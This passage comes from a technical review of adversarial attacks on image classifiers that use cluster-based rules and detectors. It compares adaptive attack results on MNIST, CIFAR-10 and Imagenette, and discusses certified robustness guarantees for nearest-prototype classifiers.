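| Auto-PGD | 97.6% | 68.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.0% | 73.6% |
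| FGSM | 98.0% | 73.8% |
| Square Attack | 97.6% | 89.2% |
| Pixel flips | 97.0% | 51.7% |
| Rotation | 95.9% | 50.3% |
| Frequency changes | 95.1% | 49.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 85.7% | 49.8% |

The Mahalanobis detector does no better than chance on the last four. It may miss them entirely, or it may flag clean and altered images alike, as the JPEG experiments suggest.

The comparison may have been unfair to the baseline, however. In the 2018 experiments, it reached an AUROC of 99.9% against FGSM on CIFAR-10, high enough that a well-placed threshold should classify almost every image correctly. Kaul and colleagues reported an accuracy of 73.8%. Smaller perturbations, a regression trained on other attacks, or a badly placed threshold could explain part of the gap.

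Their results for a vision transformer, a different type of image network, suggest that the Mahalanobis detector's threshold was poorly chosen. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.65 and 0.67 on all six attacks. A detector that flags every image in a set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. The Mahalanobis detector was therefore probably flagging nearly everything. If so, a different threshold might have improved its score considerably, and the comparison exaggerates the new detector's lead.

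## Attacks that take the cluster rule into account

Nearly all the relabelling and detection results so far come from attacks that weren't designed to defeat the cluster rule. An attacker who knows the rule can target it directly. Researchers have tested Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss and Mahalanobis detection against such attacks, and all three did far worse than in earlier tests.

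### Why distances and votes can be attacked

Distances to class centres, Mahalanobis distances and cosine similarities all change smoothly with the image, so an evaluator can include them in the attack's objective. They can replace the softmax loss, or be added to it if the attack has to fool both a classifier and a detector.

Neighbour votes are harder to attack because a tiny change to an image usually leaves its nearest training images the same, so the vote doesn't change and the attack has no gradient to follow. Evaluators therefore run the attack on a smooth approximation of the vote, then test the altered image against the real vote.

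A poor approximation sends the attack the wrong way, and several of the figures below dropped when somebody found a better one.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on MNIST

Papernot and McDaniel's own attack on the first layer succeeded on only 19.6% of MNIST images at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 (77/255). In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt the method with the same convolutional network and 75 neighbours per layer. They repeated the first-layer attack and compared it with their own, which approximates the votes at all layers.

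| Attack | Limit | Accuracy | Average Euclidean change | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.83% | – | 0.66 |
| First-layer attack | $\ell_\infty$, 0.2 (51/255) | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Attack on the votes | $\ell_\infty$, 0.2 (51/255) | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| First-layer attack | $\ell_2$, about 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Attack on the votes | $\ell_2$, about 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

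The last two columns cover successful attacks only. At an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, the attack on the votes reduced accuracy to zero.

Sitawarin and Wagner explain that the first-layer attack is stricter than necessary. It makes the input resemble one particular image at the first layer, on the assumption that the later layers will then match too, but an attacker only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class. In their example, the attacked image's first-layer neighbours generally still came from the correct class, but almost all its last-layer neighbours came from the wrong one.

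The method was never very robust, so the fall from 88.91% to 17.44% exaggerates how much robustness it lost. In Papernot and McDaniel's experiments, a softmax-only BIM attack with a limit of 0.25 had already reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 16.8%. Their first-layer attack was weaker than BIM.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, give a better estimate of what an attacker gains by knowing about the vote. They trained a small network to reproduce the vote and used it to guide BIM, with the settings from the original paper. Compared with the softmax-only attack, this lowered accuracy from 16.8% to 6.0% on MNIST at 0.25 (64/255), and from 17.9% to 10.2% on SVHN at 0.05 (13/255). The softmax-only attack therefore caused most of the loss in accuracy, and targeting the vote removed much of the accuracy that remained.

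The credibility score, which Papernot and McDaniel valued more than the label, also did poorly. Sitawarin and Wagner found that rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1 lowers clean accuracy on MNIST from 98.83% to 91.15%. Even then, 28% of attacked images pass when the perturbation limit is 0.2, and 43% pass when it is 0.3. If those shares refer to successful attacks, about 23% and 43% of all test images would get a wrong label without warning. Their attack did not try to raise credibility, and one that did would probably get more images past the threshold. Li and colleagues report that raising the threshold to 0.5 would reject 47.5% of clean images, close to the half expected from the method's calibration.

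The weakness seems to come more from the network's representations than from voting itself. When Sitawarin and Wagner took the vote on raw pixels, without a network, an attack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.2 lowered accuracy only from 95.74% to 85.14%. They suspect that an $\ell_\infty$ limit is poorly suited to attacking Euclidean pixel distances. But their $\ell_2$ attack also needed larger changes against the pixel vote. An average change of 6.57 still left 9.89% accuracy, while an average change of 2.16 fooled Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on every image, probably because the network's layers magnify the change before the vote.

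### Stronger attacks and a matching defence on CIFAR-10

In *ASK*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022, first posted in 2021) moved the tests to CIFAR-10 and to an adversarially trained network, a VGG16 trained at 4/255. Their attack, also called ASK, compares the image's average similarity to nearby training images of its own class with its similarity to those of other classes. They ran it and the two 2019 attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The label came from a vote of five neighbours in one or two blocks of layers.

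| Layers used for the vote | Sitawarin–Wagner attack | AdvKNN attack | ASK attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | 60.7% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| Block 4 | 50.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 54.9% | 54.1% | 41.0% |

ASK lowered accuracy by 13 to 24 points more than the better of the two older attacks. Under the 2019 attacks, the vote in block 3 looked 8 to 10 points more robust than the vote in the later block 4, but under ASK it is slightly less robust. Voting across all five blocks gave 40.1% accuracy, so adding layers did not help much either.

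The same network's softmax label kept 31.7% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so the vote in block 4 is 5 points more accurate when each rule is tested with an attack aimed at it. The advantage may be real, but one improvement to the attack had just lowered the vote's accuracy by 14 points, and another could easily lower it by 5 more.

Wang and colleagues also built a defence by adding their attack to adversarial training. It raised the block 4 vote's accuracy under ASK from 36.7% to 43.6%, and the softmax label's accuracy under PGD from 31.7% to 40.4%. The vote's lead therefore shrank from 5.1 points to 3.2. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, it shrank from 7.1 points to 0.7. The defence therefore mostly improves the network itself, and the choice of rule matters less after this training.

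The defended network's measured robustness also depends on the attack. The block 4 vote kept 68.1% accuracy under the Sitawarin–Wagner attack, 53.4% under AdvKNN and 43.6% under ASK. Testing with only the Sitawarin–Wagner attack would have overstated robust accuracy by almost 25 points.

### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Pang and colleagues reported that a network trained with their centre loss, without adversarial training, kept 24.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under untargeted PGD at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to under 0.5% at nearly the same perturbation limit (0.031).

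They became suspicious when they saw that the highest score the network passed to softmax was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Such a large gap makes the usual softmax loss very hard for an attack to use. Dividing all the scores by a large constant lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. This division changes no label, so it should not make the network itself easier to attack, and the drop meant that the original attack had been failing for numerical reasons. They then dropped softmax and attacked the distances to the centres directly.

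The published paper by Pang and colleagues describes some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation contained none. One of these, a targeted attack that reduces the distance to a wrong class's centre, left 26.6% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues used essentially the same objective. The clearest difference is that they tried every wrong class for each image instead of only one. An attack that fails to move an image into one wrong class may still move it into another, so accuracy can be 26.6% against a single target and close to zero when all nine are tried. More steps or restarts may also have helped their attack.

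The original paper already contained a hint of this. Its Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the centre-loss network with an average Euclidean change of 0.17, while an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, about ten times as much. The comparison mixes two distance measures, so it doesn't prove that the 24.8% was wrong, but it made such a high figure look doubtful.

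Almost none of the original gain in accuracy under attack remains, since an ordinary softmax network also keeps at most 1% accuracy under targeted PGD. The centre loss may still help with perturbations that are not optimised to fool the network. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, Pang and colleagues measured 69.3% accuracy with the centre loss and 52.0% with softmax, and the re-evaluation gives no reason to doubt that result.

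The re-evaluation gives a figure only for the network without adversarial training, so it is less clear what remains when adversarial training is added. In the original evaluation, networks trained on untargeted attacks had a lead of about one point over softmax. This is weak evidence, because similar attacks had overestimated the accuracy of the network without adversarial training by 24 points.

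The networks trained on targeted attacks give another reason for caution. Under untargeted PGD, they scored as follows:

| Output and loss | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Centre loss | 53.5% | 45.1% |

Doubling the limit lowered the softmax network's accuracy by 32 points and the centre-loss network's by only 8. The centre loss might be that much better against large changes, but a stalled attack would produce the same pattern. Under targeted PGD at 8/255, the centre-loss network was less accurate than the softmax network (67.0% against 69.8%).

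### Mahalanobis detection

The most recent test, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026), studied an attack that makes large, visible changes to an image, leaving it unrecognisable to people but still correctly labelled by the network. The network is confident in its label even though the image looks like coloured noise. A detector should reject such an image, because nobody can check the label by looking at it.

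The detector measured Mahalanobis distance in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate on separate clean images. It flagged 100% of these large-change images and 98% of ordinary PGD images. A detector based on the highest softmax probability caught neither kind.

Borji then included the Mahalanobis distance in the attack's objective. The detection rate fell from 100% to 0%, while the network still gave the correct label to at least 99% of the images. The changes to the images were as large as before, with a Euclidean length of about 12. A second detector, fitted on separate data, also flagged none of the images, so the attack did not depend on the first detector's exact centres and covariance matrix.

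The detection rate of a detector in an earlier layer fell from 100% to 22% when the attack targeted only the last layer, and to 0% when it targeted both. Using more layers therefore helped only when the attack did not target them. A variant with a separate covariance matrix for each class also had a detection rate of 0% once its threshold was set properly. It had initially flagged every attacked image, but its threshold had been set on the same images used to fit it, and it also flagged 77% of new clean images.

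These results bear only indirectly on small attacks that change the label. A change of length 12 is almost seven times the longest that an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows, and the attack had a minimum size but no maximum, so it had far more room to satisfy the detector. Its two aims were also easy to combine, because an image that must keep its label can stay near its own class centre, whereas a label-changing attack has to move the representation out of one cluster and well into another within a tight limit. The experiment shows that an attack can minimise Mahalanobis distance, but not that it can do so while changing the label within a limit of 8/255.

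The study by Tramèr and colleagues provides closer evidence from a different defence, which classified CIFAR-10 images from a VGG network's representation and added a detector based on KL divergence. An attack that made an image's representation match that of a real image from another class fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. The detector did not use Mahalanobis distance, but a close enough match would make that distance look normal too.

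### Whether adaptive attacks need larger changes

Even a successful adaptive attack on a cluster rule may have to change the image more than a softmax-only attack would. On MNIST at 0.25, BIM reduces the accuracy of the softmax label to 0.7%, while Li and colleagues' adaptive version reduces the accuracy of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to 6.0%. The images that Deep k-Nearest Neighbors still classifies correctly would presumably need a larger change, but its advantage is only about 5 points.

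Li and colleagues also claim that their attack needs much smaller changes than Sitawarin and Wagner's, with an average Euclidean length of 1.49 against 3.48. If the $\ell_\infty$ limit was 0.25, changing only about 36 of the 784 pixels by the full amount would give a length of 1.49. BIM normally changes many more pixels, so the two lengths may not be comparable.

Pang and colleagues found that an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.07 against a softmax network and 0.17 against one trained with the centre loss. Adversarial training raised the softmax figure to between 0.63 and 0.68. The centre loss thus increases the required change by much less than adversarial training does, and not by enough to matter at 8/255.

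Borji's attack barely had to increase the length of its perturbation to avoid the Mahalanobis detector, from 12.02 to 12.05. The attack had no upper limit on that length, so the result gives little evidence about attacks restricted to small perturbations.

### Attackers with less knowledge

In most of these tests, the attacker has the network's weights, the training data and the details of the cluster rule. Real attackers may have less. The experiments suggest that hiding the network gives much more protection than hiding the rule, which gives very little.

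Wang and colleagues tested attackers who did not know which layer supplied the vote. Attacking the wrong block left 49% to 55% accuracy, compared with 35% to 37% for attacking the right one. Attacking both blocks at once left 38.6% accuracy when only block 3 voted and 37.1% when only block 4 did. Hiding the layer from the attacker therefore preserved at most 3.5 points of accuracy. Similarly, the attack on Borji's second detector defeated it without access to its fitted values.

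Hiding the network from the attacker makes a bigger difference. Li and colleagues tested the MNIST images from their adaptive BIM attack on LeNet5, a different network trained only on clean digits. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors was 70.0% accurate on LeNet5, compared with 6.0% on the network the attack was computed for. LeNet5's softmax labels were 47.6% accurate, 22 points lower than the neighbour vote.

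That is the best result for a cluster rule in any of these tests, and it could matter to an operator who can keep a network secret. But it comes from one small network on MNIST, and the attacker did not try to imitate the hidden network. An attacker who can send queries could also use attacks that don't need gradients.

### Cluster rules combined with adversarial training

The most promising reply is that a cluster rule can be combined with adversarial training. In experiments by Wang and colleagues that combined them, the vote beat the softmax label by about 5 points with standard adversarial training and 3 with their own defence. The centre loss added about one point in tests by Pang and colleagues. These gains are small enough that a better attack could remove them.

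Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences, when added to adversarial training, made the network less robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training works only if the attack used during training reliably finds the network's mistakes. If the added defence makes that attack fail, the network trains on images that are too easy and remains vulnerable to stronger attacks.

Detection gives a larger gain, at least in reported results. *Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) added small networks to the early layers of an adversarially trained classifier. These networks learned representations in which the classes form tight clusters, and the system flagged an image when its ten nearest neighbours conflicted with the softmax label. The adaptive attack tried to change the label while moving the image towards the centre of the wrong class.

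| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ limit | Attack | Softmax label correct | Correct or flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (77/255) | PGD, softmax only | 91.20% | 97.56% | 1.96% |
| MNIST, 0.3 (77/255) | Adaptive | 92.65% | 95.62% | 1.96% |
| SVHN, 0.05 (13/255) | PGD, softmax only | 22.59% | 79.69% | 10.02% |
| SVHN, 0.05 (13/255) | Adaptive | 28.89% | 51.32% | 10.02% |

On SVHN, the detector caught 74% of the successful softmax-only attacks but only 32% of the successful adaptive ones. Avoiding the detector made the attack less effective against the softmax label, which was right 6 points more often than under plain PGD. Under the adaptive attack, the detector added 22 points, much more than changing the label rule did.

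This result may not hold against a stronger attack. Zizzo and colleagues designed the attack on their own system, and it used the distance to a class centre as a stand-in for the neighbour vote. The CIFAR-10 tests showed how much a better stand-in can change the outcome. Adversarial training also did not protect the Mahalanobis detector in Borji's experiments. On a network with 45% accuracy under PGD, the detection rate again fell from 100% to 0%, though again only for large changes that kept the label.

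Even if the SVHN figures hold, the detector is worthwhile only where attacks are common. It flags 6.04% of clean images that the network would have labelled correctly. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed attack, the detector improves the overall result only when more than about 21% of all inputs are attacked.

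## Proofs of robustness for nearest-centre labels

A better attack could lower any of the adversarial accuracies reported so far. A proof of robustness guarantees that no attack can alter the label with a change below a certain size. For the nearest-centre rule, this is easy to prove for changes to the representation but much harder for changes to the image.

### The margin

Let $d_1$ be the distance from a representation $h$ to the nearest class centre, and $d_2$ the distance to the nearest centre of any other class. Suppose an attack moves the representation by a distance $t$. By the triangle inequality, the distance to the first centre grows to at most $d_1+t$, and the distance to every other centre remains at least $d_2-t$. The label therefore cannot change while

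$$d_1+t<d_2-t,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad t<\frac{d_2-d_1}{2}.$$

This bound is called the hypothesis margin. *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proved it for any distance that comes from a norm. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that the proof needs little more than the triangle inequality. The proof therefore covers Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix, but not KL divergence or squared distances.

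With Euclidean distance, the boundary between two centres is flat, so its exact distance from $h$ is easy to compute. For a class $c$ whose centre is at distance $d_c$, it is

$$\frac{d_c^2-d_1^2}{2\lVert\mu_c-\mu_1\rVert}=\frac{d_c-d_1}{2}\cdot\frac{d_c+d_1}{\lVert\mu_c-\mu_1\rVert}.$$

The last factor is at least 1, because a path from one centre to the other through $h$ cannot be shorter than the straight line between them. The margin therefore never exceeds the exact distance to the boundary. The two are equal when $h$ lies on the line segment between the centres. In the earlier example with centres $(4,1)$ and $(1,4)$, the point $(3,2)$ lies on this segment, and both values are 0.71. At $(12,2)$, however, the margin is 1.56 and the exact distance is 7.07.

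With more than two classes, the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-nearest centre. Suppose a representation is at 0 on a line, its own class centre is at 1, and the centres of two other classes are at 2 and −2.1. The boundary with the centre at 2 is 1.5 away, but the boundary with the centre at −2.1 is only 0.55 away. Finding the exact distance to the nearest boundary therefore requires checking every other class. Half the difference between the distances to the two nearest centres, here 0.5, is a safe margin without this check.

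### From the representation to the image

A margin does not show how far a small change in the pixels can move the representation. An experiment by Voráček and Hein illustrates this problem. They classified CIFAR-10 images by their distance to stored examples in the representations of AlexNet, an older image network. This distance, called LPIPS, approximates how different two images look to people. Clean accuracy was 80.3%, and they proved that at least 40.5% of the images would keep their correct label under any attack within a chosen LPIPS limit.

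When they limited the pixel changes instead, accuracy under attack was 49% at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. The proof still holds, because it covers only attacks that keep the representation within the LPIPS limit, and small pixel changes evidently moved many representations beyond it.

A guarantee for the image needs a limit on how much the network stretches distances. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, state the connection as a composition theorem. Suppose the representation of an image $x$ has margin $r$, and that near $x$

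$$\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert .$$

Any change to the image shorter than $r/L$ then moves the representation by less than $r$, so the label stays the same.

If the nearest centre is at distance 1, the nearest centre of another class is at distance 5, and $L$ is 10, the margin is $(5-1)/2=2$ and the guaranteed input radius is $2/10=0.2$. The limit $L$ has to hold between $x$ and every image within 0.2 of it, but it need not hold further away or between two other images. Khan and colleagues require it at every distance from $x$ in their definition.

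This radius of 0.2 is measured in Euclidean distance over the whole image. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by $\epsilon$ gives a change of length $28\epsilon$, so the radius guarantees protection against $\ell_\infty$ attacks only up to about 0.007, which is less than 2/255.

A small $L$ is not enough by itself, because halving every coordinate of the representations halves both $L$ and the margin, which leaves $r/L$ unchanged. The network has to keep the classes far apart while responding weakly to small changes in the image.

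Khan and colleagues admit that the theorem is somewhat trivial, and Hess and colleagues had already used a Lipschitz constant similarly. The difficulty is finding a value of $L$ that holds. Li and Shoukry's theorem behind KoALA also assumes that an attack moves the representation only a limited distance, and Wang's analysis of distance outputs also takes the movement as given.

### Three outputs and two kinds of training

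Khan and colleagues tested whether training a network to stretch distances less makes it more robust. They used small convolutional networks, with two convolutional layers and 16 final coordinates on MNIST, and three layers and 64 coordinates on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They trained each network with a linear softmax output, once in the ordinary way and once with a penalty on stretching. They then froze the network and fitted two other outputs to the same representations:

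- A linear support-vector machine, which looks for flat boundaries that leave a wide gap between classes.
- A prototype output, which stores one labelled image per class and picks the class whose stored image has the nearest representation. Training adjusts the pixels of these stored images, so the prototypes act as class centres but are not averages.

The table gives clean accuracy and, for MNIST, the average Euclidean change that a Carlini-Wagner attack needed to alter the label. Each figure is an average over five splits of the training set.

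| Training | Output | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | Carlini-Wagner change, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Linear | 98.24% | 78.97% | 73.20% | 0.91 |
| Ordinary | Support-vector | 98.34% | 78.79% | 78.14% | 0.91 |
| Ordinary | Prototype | 97.82% | 79.18% | 76.40% | 1.57 |
| Lipschitz | Linear | 98.36% | 76.31% | 65.19% | 1.79 |
| Lipschitz | Support-vector | 98.46% | 76.82% | 68.35% | 1.79 |
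| Lipschitz | Prototype | 98.09% | 76.49% | 67.19% | 2.93 |

On MNIST, Lipschitz training roughly doubled the size of the change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed, with either a linear or a prototype output. Switching from a linear to a prototype output multiplied that size by 1.7 with ordinary training and by 1.6 with Lipschitz training. The two effects therefore seem largely independent, and neither method greatly reduces accuracy on clean digits.

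The other attacks had $\ell_\infty$ limits. With both Lipschitz training and prototypes, the network kept about 81% accuracy under FGSM at 0.20 (51/255) and 43% at 0.40 (102/255). Under 40 steps of PGD at 0.20, it kept 52.9%, while all three ordinarily trained versions were close to zero, so the prototype output alone was not enough at this limit. The 0.20 is the largest change allowed to any one pixel, so it is not comparable with the Euclidean radius of 0.2 in the worked example.

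The benefits were smaller on colour images. On CIFAR-10, the combination did best under FGSM and PGD, but the Carlini-Wagner attack needed the same average change, 0.194, to fool prototypes with either kind of training. On Imagenette, the Lipschitz-trained support-vector output did best under PGD over most of the useful range, followed by Lipschitz-trained prototypes. Under FGSM, the Lipschitz-trained prototypes did best at limits of about 0.016 (4/255) and above, but their accuracy was only 10.8% at the largest limit, 17/255.

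Lipschitz training raised the change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed against Imagenette prototypes from 0.387 to 0.414, an increase smaller than the variation between runs. Against an ordinary network with a linear output, the same attack needed 0.36 in one run and 0.46 in another. The 0.46 is higher than both prototype figures, although Khan and colleagues write that prototypes required clearly larger changes on this dataset.

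They also give conflicting accounts of how Lipschitz training affects the linear and support-vector outputs on colour images. In the results section they describe a clear improvement at small attack sizes, but in the discussion they say the improvement is confined to MNIST. The safest reading is that any gain on colour images is small and disappears as the attack grows.

### Whether the prototype output is really harder to attack

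Khan and colleagues consider the output rule the more important factor, because prototypes outperformed the linear outputs even without Lipschitz training. They attribute this to the prototype classifier's margin, which a linear softmax output lacks.

This explanation cannot be right, because with one prototype per class, the prototype rule is itself linear in the representation. A linear layer also has a margin, and the distance to its boundary is just as easy to calculate. The prototypes may still have produced better-placed boundaries.

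The attacks also used different losses. FGSM and PGD increased the cross-entropy loss for the linear and support-vector outputs, but the prototype classifier's own training loss for the prototypes. Part of the difference in results may arise because one loss is easier to attack. Khan and colleagues could have checked this by rewriting the prototype classifier as a linear layer that assigns the same labels, as they did with the support-vector machine, and running the same cross-entropy attack on all three outputs.

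In early experiments, they mistakenly had the attack increase the Lipschitz penalty along with the classification loss, which made the networks look far more robust than they were. The final experiments fixed this but used only one random start for PGD and did not include AutoAttack.

### Why the radius is empirical

Lipschitz training discourages stretching without ruling it out. For each training image $x_i$, it creates a neighbour $y_i$ by adding Gaussian noise, and adds the following penalty to the usual loss:

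$$\lambda\sum_i\max\Big(0,\ \lVert h(x_i)-h(y_i)\rVert^2-L^2\lVert x_i-y_i\rVert^2\Big).$$

The penalty is zero for a pair that the network stretches by no more than the target $L$, which was 0.032 in the main experiments. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the training enforces the target. Khan and colleagues measured how often sampled pairs still exceeded it:

| Dataset | Weight $\lambda$ | Pairs above the target | Average stretch | Clean accuracy |
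|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 87% | 0.049 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 0.200 | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98% | 0.103 | 76.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

The main experiments used a weight of 10, so a quarter of the MNIST pairs and nearly all the CIFAR-10 pairs broke the limit. Some pairs still broke the limit at a weight of 100, which also lowered clean accuracy on Imagenette by 46 points compared with a weight of 1. Khan and colleagues therefore call their robustness empirical rather than certified.

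Even a violation rate of zero would not prove the limit, because random noise seldom points in the direction an attacker would choose. For example, a linear map on 784 pixels could stretch one direction by a factor of 10 and flatten all the others to zero. This map multiplies the length of random noise by about 0.3 on average, but an attacker can choose a perturbation in the stretched direction, whose length it multiplies by 10.

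The sampled neighbours are also too far away. On MNIST, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, so its Euclidean length was almost always between 2.6 and 3.0. If the guaranteed radius were 0.2, none of the sampled neighbours would be inside the region where the theorem requires $L$ to hold. A network could respond sharply to tiny changes and still have a low average stretch over a distance of 2.8.

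### A proven limit from averaging over noise

Another approach changes the network so that a theorem supplies $L$. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and average their representations. If each representation has length one and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the exact average can never stretch distances by more than

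$$L=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\approx\frac{0.8}{\sigma}.$$

This limit holds for every image and every direction. More noise lowers it, but also blurs the image and can bring the classes closer together. The method assigns labels by the nearest class centre, using only one or five labelled examples of each class. It then divides the distance to the boundary by $L$ to get the guaranteed radius.

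A computer cannot calculate the exact average, so Pautov and colleagues estimate the distance to the boundary from a sample of noisy copies, allowing a small chance of error. On one graphics processor, certifying an image took about 0.04 seconds with 1,000 copies and 4.7 seconds with 100,000. The guarantee covers the label given by the averaged representation, which may differ from the original network's label.

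Their printed formula for the distance to the boundary mistakenly divides by the squared distance between the two centres instead of the distance itself, which would double the guaranteed radius if the centres were 0.5 apart. It also considers only the two nearest centres, although a third may have a closer boundary. Any radii computed from the printed formula could therefore be too large. Both problems are easy to fix with the formula from Voráček and Hein.

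### Prototype classifiers that compare pixels

Stretching is not a problem if the classifier compares images pixel by pixel, because the margin then applies directly to the image. In 2020, Saralajew and colleagues certified such classifiers with many learned prototypes per class. Their certificate covers changes measured in the norm the classifier uses to find the nearest prototype, so using Euclidean distance gives a Euclidean guarantee and using the largest pixel difference gives an $\ell_\infty$ guarantee.

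Voráček and Hein replaced the margin with the exact distance to the boundary. They also accounted for the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, which limits the changes an attacker can make. On MNIST, the margin guaranteed an average Euclidean radius of 0.39 for their classifier, but the true average was 1.99. For the Euclidean classifier from 2020, the exact calculation raised certified accuracy at a Euclidean size of 1.58 from the margin's 34.4% to 67.1%.

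A Euclidean prototype classifier can also have guarantees in other norms. Replacing the Euclidean distance between the two prototypes in the formula with the sum of their absolute coordinate differences gives the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that reaches a boundary. At $(12,2)$ in the earlier example, this is $60/(2\times 6)=5$, and moving both coordinates by 5 reaches the boundary at $(7,7)$. In this way, Voráček and Hein certified 85.8% accuracy on MNIST against all changes of size up to 1 in $\ell_1$, 0.3 in $\ell_2$ or 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$. A neural network trained for the same purpose reached 79.2%.

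The table compares certified accuracy, the share of test images that provably keep the correct label, with that of neural networks from the same two papers. The guarantee for the network with random smoothing is probabilistic.

| Classifier | Dataset | Change covered | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, 2020 | MNIST | $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 (77/255) | 96.3% | 79.4% |
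| Network trained with interval bounds | MNIST | $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 (77/255) | 98.3% | 92.0% |
| Prototypes, 2022 | MNIST | $\ell_2$, 1.58 | 97.3% | 73.0% |
| Network with a built-in Lipschitz limit | MNIST | $\ell_2$, 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| Prototypes, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 40.7% | 20.4% |
| Network trained with interval bounds | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 49.5% | 32.0% |
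| Prototypes with adjustable variation, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 59.5% | 44.0% |
| Network with random smoothing | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Prototypes did better only for MNIST digits with changes measured by Euclidean distance. On CIFAR-10, comparing pixels gave poor accuracy even on clean images, so later work returned to representations from deep networks.

The 2020 certificate can also be used to detect attacks. If an attack of size at most $\epsilon$ changed an image's label, the attacked image must have a margin of at most $\epsilon$, since otherwise the original would have the same label. Rejecting every image with a margin of at most $\epsilon$ therefore catches every such attack, including adaptive ones. Saralajew and colleagues found that this would also reject about 20% of clean images on MNIST with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3.

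### Comparing the certificates with softmax

A linear softmax output also has an exact certificate. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) derives it for a linear classifier applied to a linear compression of the pixels. The Euclidean radius is the distance to the nearest boundary between the predicted class and any other, which follows from the earlier formula for a linear layer. The compression can be included in the weights, so the radius applies directly to the image. In a deep network, the same formula gives a margin in the last hidden layer, which must again be divided by $L$ to give a guarantee for the image.

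This allows a direct comparison of the two labels in one network, because $L$ is the same for both. In the earlier two-class example, a representation at class B's centre is 0.89 from the softmax boundary and 2.12 from the nearest-centre boundary. With $L=10$, the guaranteed radii are 0.089 for softmax and 0.212 for the nearest centre. At class A's centre, softmax has the larger guaranteed radius, 0.313 compared with 0.212.

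The 2025 result provides a way to make this comparison but does not update the accuracy table. The neural networks in the table date from 2022 or earlier, so their figures do not show how prototype classifiers compare with today's best certified softmax networks.
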